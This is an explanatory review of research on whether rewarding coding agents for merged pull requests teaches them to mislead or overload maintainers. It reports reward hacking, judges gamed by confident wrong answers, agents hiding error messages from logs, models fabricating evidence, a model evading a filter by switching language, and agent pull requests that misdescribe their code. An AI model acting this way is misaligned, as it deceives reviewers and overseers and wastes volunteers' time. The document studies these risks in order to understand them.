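*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) defines J as the difference a1 − a0 and shows that it governs the training method described earlier, which compares several attempts at one task. On average, a correct attempt's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. In the example, this gap is 1.2 at the start and 0.87 after persuasion. When J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers. When J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted. They conclude that when J is positive, errors in the reward mostly slow learning without changing the final result.

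The analysis assumes that maintainers' errors fall at random among the wrong answers, but a persuasive agent can steer them toward a particular wrong answer. The analysis therefore isn't reassuring here, even though maintainers probably do better than chance.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add long lists of decimal numbers, using a deliberately faulty checker. Random mistakes only delayed learning. In other runs, the checker also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation program output with an arbitrary number in it, and its accuracy fell nearly to zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% with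 "Certainly", 0.6% with "python", and 85.6% with an accurate checker.

The outcome depended largely on how common the rewarded behaviour was before training and whether it tended to go with correct answers. Common behaviours spread, and did the most damage if they went with wrong answers. Rare behaviours that went with wrong answers died out. If the same holds for pull requests, training on merges would spread long, confident descriptions, which agents already write, more readily than threats to maintainers, which are presumably rare at the start.

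Models can also learn to evade wrongful refusals. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that refused every answer in English, even correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other kept answering in English but added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Maintainers who refuse patches for looking AI-generated may give agents a similar incentive to hide signs that an AI wrote the patch.

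Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and also concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce an error. They found no training study on checking long agent tasks, so applying their conclusion to pull requests is an inference from simpler settings, mostly mathematics.

### What a refusal costs

In the model so far, a refusal scores 0, the same as sending nothing, so an agent that can choose how many requests to send has no reason to hold any back. On average, ten careful requests that each have an 80% chance of acceptance bring 8 merges, while a hundred careless ones that each have a 10% chance bring 10 merges and leave volunteers with 90 requests to refuse.

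A developer could subtract a penalty c for each refusal. If p is the chance of acceptance, a submission earns p − c·(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If an accepted patch earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 1, submitting raises an agent's expected score only when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. If a rejected patch loses 9 points, the chance must be above 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests of factual knowledge. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" loses none, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t.

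That proposal penalizes wrong answers, so a model does best by knowing when it is right. Penalizing refusals instead rewards an agent for knowing when a maintainer will accept its patch. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the agent can tell that its patch is wrong. At the start, submitting the patch earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the agent does better to hold it back. Once persuasion raises the chance of a merge to 0.5, submitting it earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, and the penalty no longer deters the agent from submitting a patch it knows is wrong.

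A heavier penalty for refusals discourages the agent from flooding maintainers with requests, but it also increases the reward for avoiding or reversing each refusal. If a merge scores 1 and a refusal scores −c, turning a refusal into a merge gains 1 + c points, which is 2 when c is 1 and 10 when c is 9. The agent might do this by fixing the patch, but also by arguing or by sending the same change again. If requests without a decision score 0, the agent avoids losing c points just by stopping a maintainer from closing one.

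### When the proxy rises and quality falls

Economists studied a version of this problem long before language models. An employer who cannot observe all of a worker's effort has to pay for results, and the worker then puts effort into the results that are paid for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's example of a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores, who spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Paying the teacher a fixed salary may be better, even though the scores measure something real.

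*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In its model, an agent divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Suppose a patch's readability and its behaviour on unusual inputs matter equally, but reviewers see only readability. Suppose also that the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to what the developer wants. Behaviour on unusual inputs then counts half as much as readability. If each kind of quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into readability, although an even split would be best.

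Wang and Huang conclude that such distortion is inevitable. Their proof shows the direction of the distortion, but its size depends on how strongly the evaluation influences the agent, which nobody has measured for merges. Their model also assumes the agent can improve each quality separately. Where readable code also tends to be correct, rewarding readability would do less harm.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the predicted pattern in models trained to satisfy checklists for good answers. On seven-point scales, AI judges that did not use the checklist rated one trained model 1.07 points higher than its starting version for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. A stronger grader roughly halved the decline in overall quality but could not eliminate it, because even a grader that applies a checklist perfectly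 does not score what the checklist leaves out.

Pushing a proxy until it keeps rising while the thing it stood for stalls or falls is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, whose labels would have cost too much. The gold model compared pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned to predict its choices, and a language model then trained on the smaller models' scores. At first both scores rose. Later the smaller models' scores went on rising while the gold score fell, along a curve of the form:

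gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

Here d is how far training has moved the language model from its original behaviour, α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. More labels gave a higher gold score and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the smaller models predicted little better than chance.

Later studies found similar curves in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that use no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical checklists peaked at 31.2% on a separate medical test at about step 240. Over the next 360 steps, its test score fell while its proxy score rose to 72%.

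More data improves the achievable gain from training only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that this gain grows roughly with √min(log n, K), where n is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. A developer who optimises past that limit risks overoptimisation. The result concerns choices between two answers, so it carries over only loosely to merges, where a maintainer accepts or refuses a single patch.

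This applies most directly to a critic trained to predict merges. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model stands in for human judgement, and the loss comes from predicting that judgement badly. More merge data could improve a critic's predictions without making the maintainers' decisions more accurate. Training on the maintainers' live decisions instead removes the critic's errors but not the maintainers' errors.

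### Reviewers who see only part of the work

Maintainers make some of those errors because they don't see everything the agent did. They see the diff, the description and perhaps automatic check results, but usually not the failed attempts or the tests the agent chose not to run. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what training on human feedback rewards in such cases. They compare the true value of the agent's work with the value a person would estimate from the visible part. With unlimited feedback, training favours the behaviour with the highest estimated value.

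They define two ways for this to go wrong, each relative to the behaviour that would truly be best:

- *Deceptive inflation* makes people overestimate the work more, on average, while raising its apparent value.
- *Overjustification* makes people underestimate the work less, but at a cost that leaves its true value lower.

In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can redirect error messages so that the log does not record them. A trusting evaluator prefers a clean log to one that shows a failure, so training rewards the agent for hiding the error. Deceptive inflation, as defined, does not require an intention to deceive. In the example of overjustification, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious evaluator takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to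 produce a long log, even though the evaluator would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, trained behaviour that looks best but is not must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. An agent that leaves a failed test out of its description is engaging in deceptive inflation, which raises a0. An agent that adds pages of evidence to a simple correct fix is engaging in overjustification, which may raise a1 but takes up the maintainer's time.

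The theorem allows evaluators to have mistaken beliefs but assumes those beliefs don't change. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved would discount a clean log correctly, and the problem would disappear. Maintainers do become warier with experience, which should reduce the reward for hiding failures. But the second example shows that an evaluator who is too suspicious rewards the agent for providing excessive evidence. The experiments used toy problems with simulated evaluators, so they confirm the reasoning but don't show how often either failure would occur in code review.

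### Reviewers whom the agent can change

An agent may also change the reviewer. Over a long discussion, a maintainer can grow more trusting, more tired or less strict, and then judge the same patch differently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting the reward depend on a person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter.

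In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it makes him a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. If the system adds up his reactions, the total is positive from the third showing on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change once and not change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, influencing the person is the best policy over a long enough period.

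Shortening the period is only a partial remedy. A system that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by converting Bob, but it will still choose clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later. Similarly, an agent rewarded separately for each pull request gains nothing in training from building trust for later ones, though it can still influence the maintainer during a single review. A reward that covers months of work on one project could favour earning trust with easy changes and then using that trust to get weaker ones merged. Qi and colleagues found higher merge rates for agents with a record at a project, which suggests that such trust may help get changes merged. However, the longer period would also include any ban that followed the bad merges.

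Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human feedback to an objective that counts only a person's final view, after any influence has taken effect. Rewarding merges fits this closely, because the maintainer decides after reading the agent's description and replies. The agent gets the same reward whether the maintainer gives in to pressure or is convinced by good reasons. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence a person would welcome, so a better formula for adding up merges would not separate explanation from pressure.

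### Where the argument could fail

A reward for merges favours influencing the reviewer's decision as well as writing good patches. An agent will learn to influence the decision only if it has some means of doing so, training lasts long enough to reinforce the behaviour, and it is easier than writing correct code.

Language models do seem able to learn to persuade reviewers. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made small models more persuasive to another model, and also to models not used in the training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding only the change in a listener's belief substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, some of which came from the model's own mistakes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the factors that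 made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Political opinions are a poor comparison for code, because a maintainer can test code by running it. An agent that cannot write its own descriptions or replies would also have far fewer ways to persuade, though it could still shape how the code looks.

Maintainers may accept more wrong patches even if no agent learns to persuade them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI checkers caught fewer of the errors made by stronger models, because those errors sat within consistent, well-structured reasoning. In one case Gupta and Joshi report, a checker rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If human reviewers respond similarly, the share of wrong patches they accept (a0) rises as agents improve, and the reward for correctness shrinks. An agent whose patches are nearly all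 correct would still get few wrong ones merged, because it would submit few.

Enough training is harder to get, because merges are sparse, slow to arrive and heavily dependent on the project. In the OpenHands data, Wang and colleagues also found that signs of poor work, such as insufficient testing, were linked to failure much less consistently when success meant a merge or code survival than when it meant passing benchmark tests. An agent trained on such a weak signal might learn little about persuasion or anything else. A developer can supplement merges with a critic that scores every attempt, but this reintroduces the risk of overoptimisation.

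An agent that is often rewarded by mistake does not necessarily learn to exploit those mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or roughly a hundred extra ones. In the main experiment, the original tests led to rewards for 2,821 attempts that the extra tests rejected, and about half of these attempts contained real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new problems, and the share of wrongly rewarded attempts had not grown. Training seems to have rewarded errors the model already made without teaching it to exploit gaps in the tests. However, the models had no more than 1.5 billion parameters, and they were graded by fixed tests, which cannot be persuaded as human reviewers can.

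The remaining condition, that persuading reviewers is easier than writing a correct patch, depends on the task. Where correct fixes are easy to find, training on merges should mostly teach the agent to find them. On hard problems, each bug may need its own solution, but the agent can reuse a reassuring style of description for all of them. One of Egashira and colleagues' faulty checkers accepted answers that were close to the correct number, and by about step 50 almost every attempt earned the reward. After that, the reward provided little incentive for more exact answers.

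Strong automatic tests reduce the reward an agent can gain through persuasion. Suppose the developer rewards a merge only if the patch also passes tests that accept every correct patch and catch 90% of wrong ones, regardless of how the patch is described. In the earlier example, raising a0 from 0.2 to 0.5 then adds 1.5 rewarded submissions per 100 instead of 15. With a0 at 0.5, raising the share of correct patches by one percentage point increases the share of rewarded submissions by 0.85 points, compared with 0.4 without the tests. But the tests don't reduce the incentive to push through correct patches that a project doesn't want.

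Few test suites are that strong. As *Arctic-SWE* (2026) explains, the person who writes the tests for a pull request usually already has the fix, and writes them more to protect it from later changes than to reject wrong alternatives. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark, the tests accepted a patch designed to pass without solving the problem. An agent that learned to write such patches could get them merged by a maintainer who relied on the tests.

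## Does training on human approval make wrong work more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training on human approval can make wrong work more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a language model on a reward model's predictions of people's ratings. Wen and colleagues applied it to two tasks with known right answers, then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training. People approved more of the work produced after training, although hardly more of it was correct. Critics have since found serious flaws in one of the two tasks.

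### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, the model receives a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picks one of two answers and writes an argument for its choice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on this task in two separate runs. One run used a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for the same kind of question. The other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

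In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of similar size writes a Python program to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle has 34 tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests, and 0 to any other. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

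Thirty-five freelancers with experience in reading tasks evaluated the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. All the evaluators had passed a screening round, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had produced the work. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator thought it was more than 50% likely to be correct.

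| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares answers to the same questions. After the first run, the evaluators did worse than chance.

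The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the rise in errors. Error rates rose for 90% of the students and more than 70% of the readers, too many for a few gullible people to account for the result.

### How the errors became harder to find

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators tried, usually three to five. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its puzzle. The model's program for the same puzzle before training passed 58.3%, but its clear structure let evaluators find the mistake easily.

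The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. This made them hard to follow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The reward explains much of this without assuming that the model understands people. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on harder ones gets full reward when graded on two easy tests, and people short of time also write easy tests.

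In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's evidence more believable. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by supporting the other, while the trained model argued for one answer throughout and made subtler causal errors.

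Wen and colleagues also tried to catch wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model from this experiment.

### Training on correctness instead

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training, but rewarded the reading model only for the correct answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Correctness rose on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than under the original rewards.

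Reinforcement learning in general therefore doesn't seem to make a model's errors more convincing. The reward changed between the runs, which suggests that mistakes in the original rewards were the cause. In the reading task, rewarding correct answers didn't improve the model's arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who ranked the models by approval alone would therefore have preferred the less accurate one.

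On the programming task, however, the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. The control therefore supports the claim about human approval only to the extent that two easy tests resemble a hurried person's check, and the correlations suggest they do.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reading task gave the model little chance to learn which answer was correct. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it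 judged that 86–88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough to settle the question.

A model in that position can only guess an answer and argue for it persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

In a corrected rerun of the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward, both models received the full passage, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model had to reason before answering. With these changes, training on predicted approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

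The critics attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up doesn't fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have helped. They also count only falling accuracy as reward hacking, so they would miss a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed constant. And they did not repeat the human evaluation, which leaves open whether the repaired model's remaining errors would fool more people.

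Wen's team replied that the flaws were part of the design. They argued that people who check a long document in a few minutes cannot read all of it either, and that developers with limited computing power do cut long inputs. They had also never prompted the model to deceive evaluators or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of weak supervision. It fits less well with the paper, which presents the training as standard practice and does not mention that the reward model lacked the passage. The human evaluators did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

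The criticism weakens the programming result less. The training code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But the critics did not retrain that model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. If the control run had the same limits, the limits cannot explain why its errors were easier to catch.

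Whether training on pull request approvals makes wrong work more convincing depends largely on how well the approver can check the work. A maintainer who has the whole project and runs the patch is in a similar position to the reward model in the repaired experiment, while one who merges because the description is good is closer to the reward model that never saw the passage.

### The same pattern with AI judges

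Newer experiments avoid the missing-text problem by using math problems, which the judge can see in full. However, the judges are AI models, so these studies test the mechanism but not its effect on human judges.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge read each solution without an answer key and voted eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept climbing. The judge's votes also became a poorer guide to whether a solution was correct. The same model trained on correct answers peaked at 77.3%. Training on approval therefore improved accuracy at first, but a developer without an answer key would not have known when to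 stop training.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found less benefit with much smaller models on school-level word problems. In one pairing, a weak judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to nearly 100% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Under the strongest judge, a larger model's acceptance rate rose from 66% to 78% while its accuracy stayed at 61%. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

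Wang also ran a control like the one in the 2024 experiment, rewarding correct answers. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' verdicts caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so its results are weaker evidence about the cause. Better judges limited the damage, as the larger judge in each model family ended up accepting fewer of the errors that training had produced.

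Errors that fool one judge may fool others. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which models trained on their own verdicts raised their pass rate from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. The errors therefore seem to be plausible in general rather than tailored to one judge, though nobody showed them to people. The experiment also suppressed the models' reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left room for a large gap between pass rate and accuracy. As Zhou points out, that gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers.

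A sceptical audience may not discourage false claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* trained models to play a prosecutor arguing for conviction before a juror, also played by a model. The training increased false and misleading claims most when the juror was hard to persuade. A code reviewer can check more than a juror can, but this result is a reason not to assume that scepticism alone would make an agent honest.

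Other evidence is less worrying. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded wrong answers, the model mostly memorised each wrong answer for that specific question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had helped train 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

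The form of an answer carried over to new questions more easily than wrong facts did. Training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, because a model can answer any question at length, while a wrong fact about one question is useless for the next. If the same holds for code, an agent that gets one faulty patch merged will learn little about getting a different fault past a reviewer, but it may learn to write similar descriptions for later patches. Unlike Wang's runs, these included a penalty that kept each model close to its original behaviour, which may have limited what carried over.

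Wrongly rejecting a few correct answers can also teach a model to withhold many others. In one set of runs, a strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The trained Llama model then declined to answer 98% of such questions that it had previously got right, although it usually still gave the right capital when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". An agent trained on merges might similarly stop offering a whole class of useful changes after a few rejections.

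### What agents write about their patches

The description in a pull request has the same role as the argument in the reading task, and a busy maintainer may rely on it. Several studies from 2026 compare descriptions with code or examine what influences reviewers. They describe how agents and reviewers behave now. None of them trained an agent on merges, so they can identify weaknesses that such training might exploit but cannot show that it would exploit them.

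Reviewers want explanations, particularly from agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For added tests, 81 respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human ones, and 39 were more willing. For refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing and 21 were more willing. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanations from a person.

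An agent's explanation of its work can mislead reviewers into accepting errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. When an explanation argued only for the answer, an especially large share of the answers they judged correct were wrong. That share was lowest when the explanation gave points for and against. An agent rewarded when reviewers merge its work has no obvious reason to include the points against it.

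Descriptions that plainly contradict the code appear to be rare. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 closed requests from the AIDev dataset and flagged 406, or 1.7%, as serious mismatches. They also sorted 432 requests with partial or complete mismatches by hand:

- 45.4% claimed changes that the code did not contain.
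- 22.0% left out significant changes.
- 18.8% had only placeholder or generic text.

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from one agent, so it may overstate how strongly projects penalize misdescription. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and projects merged only eight of those. For the other four agents together, projects merged about 62% of flagged requests and 82% of the rest. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases announcing that work is about to start, so some of Copilot's mismatches may also have been unfinished drafts.

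The automatic score is a crude check of whether a description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. On 600 requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it caught just over half of the real mismatches. It also cannot detect whether a patch does what its description says. A request may score well if the agent says it fixed a crash and edits the right file but leaves the crash in place.

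Other measures of similarity have the same weakness. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resemble their code changes slightly more closely than people's do, with agents averaging 0.83 to people's 0.78 on one measure and 0.94 to 0.93 on another. But *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which also uses similarity scores, cautions that such scores may not capture factual correctness.

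When Qi and colleagues tested the code in a set of merged performance fixes, they found that nearly half of the descriptions left out a change in the program's behaviour. The sample is small, covers one kind of task and does not show whether the omissions were deliberate, but it suggests that 1.7% greatly understates how often descriptions omit something important. Maintainers reject many obvious mismatches between description and code, so rewarding merges would probably teach an agent to avoid those. It would not discourage omissions that maintainers do not notice.

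Reviewers' decisions can also depend on who they think wrote the work. Iannone and Camporese (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had participants choose between two security patches, then told them that a person had written one of the two. Some switched to that patch, although AI models had written both. Most ignored the information, so the effect may be modest, but it adds to the incentive to hide signs of AI authorship.

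Some tactics from the 2024 experiment would not carry over to maintainers. Its programming model made errors harder to find partly by writing code that was hard to read. The evaluators only had to decide whether a program worked, but maintainers also have to keep working with the code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers' reasons for accepting or rejecting a change mostly concerned readability and correctness. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* also reports that merge rates fall as changes get larger. Earlier studies found no clear benefit from added tests, or from longer descriptions within a single agent's requests. If training on merges did produce convincing errors, they would more likely be in short, tidy patches than in tangled programs like those that misled the student evaluators.

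## Can an agent gain merges by wearing reviewers down?

Even an unconvincing wrong patch can get merged if the maintainer has no time to read it. Maintainers were short of time long before coding agents existed, but the effort of writing a patch kept the number of requests down. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls that effort a natural gate. He sits on the steering council of Django, a widely used web framework, and thinks most of the people now overwhelming maintainers are trying to help.

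An agent can write a patch in minutes, while a person may need hours to check it. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study at Cisco, which concluded that nobody should review faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At that speed, a 1,500-line patch takes three to four hours. AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

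Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for reviews. Ten requests would get half an hour each, but fifty would get six minutes each, enough to read 40 to 50 lines at the Cisco speed. The volunteer can let the queue grow, refuse more requests unread, or read less carefully, and only the last of these helps an agent get a wrong patch merged.

### The growth in requests

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported 43.2 million merged pull requests a month, up 23% in a year. According to basilsworkshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, GitHub's chief technology officer put the figure at 90 million in 2026 and attributed the rise to agents. These totals cover all kinds of projects, so they are a poor measure of the load on volunteers. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents' activity on GitHub, found signs of an agent in 17.4% of about 8,000 recent public pull requests in mid-2026.

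*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate for established open source projects. It compares 2025 activity in 294 popular projects with a forecast based on the previous two years. Contributors opened about 520 more requests a week than forecast, an increase of 6.8%. Among people who sent a project only one request, the merge rate was 18% below the forecast. But these people sent only about 25 of the 520 extra requests, so they did not cause most of the growth. The method also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in 2025, and the data end before the steeper rise of 2026.

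Apache DataFusion, an open source query engine, is an example of that later rise. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, described it in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026) and *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (December 2026). The project had about 300 open requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500. On some days, automatic checks took over seven hours to start.

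DataFusion is written in Rust, and Amplifying estimates that agents' requests in that language rose by 247% between August and October, to 703,000 a month. The project's experience may therefore be common among Rust projects, though not necessarily elsewhere.

The new requests took time from other people's work. Lamb wrote that regular contributors often waited weeks for him, while his comments on new requests often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. He also noticed maintainers approving requests apparently because a coding agent had approved them. When he insisted on changes, the results could be much better. One request shrank from more than 1,200 lines of changes to a clear patch of 191 lines after several revisions.

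Other maintainers describe a similar drain on their time, even from correct patches. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes receiving three AI-written requests that correctly fixed spelling and grammar in comments. He suspected the sender mainly wanted the credit, and he closed all three without comment. Verschelde, of the game engine Godot, called low-quality AI requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing" in a post that Raskin and colleagues cite.

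*What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (De Icaza, 2026) is more positive. De Icaza estimates that AI is involved in 80% of the requests to his terminal library. Over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right, and he values them as evidence of problems that real users had. He pays for AI reviewers to check each patch before he reads it line by line. SwiftTerm receives fewer requests than DataFusion, so his method may not be enough for a busier project.

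### Patch size, workload and missed bugs

The Cisco study covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change exceeded 200 lines or when they read too fast. The article adds, based partly on other research, that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. The company that sold the review software ran the study, and the article leaves out most of the statistics. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a 2019 study that also found reviews more effective on smaller changes.

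Workload has been studied less. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined 28,127 reviews from 2013 at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015). They traced later bug fixes to the changes that introduced the faulty lines, and counted a review as having missed a bug if it approved one of those changes. By this measure, 54% of reviews missed a bug. That figure is probably too high, because Mozilla's tracker also lists new features as bugs.

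Reviewers with more requests waiting missed bugs more often, but the difference was small. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, their model implies that the chance of a missed bug rises by about 3 percentage points when the number of waiting requests goes from 2 to 20, and by about 7 points when a patch doubles from 34 lines, the median, to 68. Part of the effect of size is that longer patches contain more bugs to miss. The model explains only about 13% of the variation, so neither figure is a good guide to a single review.

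An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives firmer evidence that developers accept more incorrect revisions when the code is more complex. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Telling them that an AI had written the code made no clear difference.

These results suggest that an agent with a wrong patch is more likely to get it merged by making it large or complicated than by lengthening the queue. But maintainers can refuse a patch because it is too large, and an earlier study found that merge rates fall with size. Agents already differ greatly in the size of their requests. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that Claude Code's were about eight times the median size of those from the other groups it compared.

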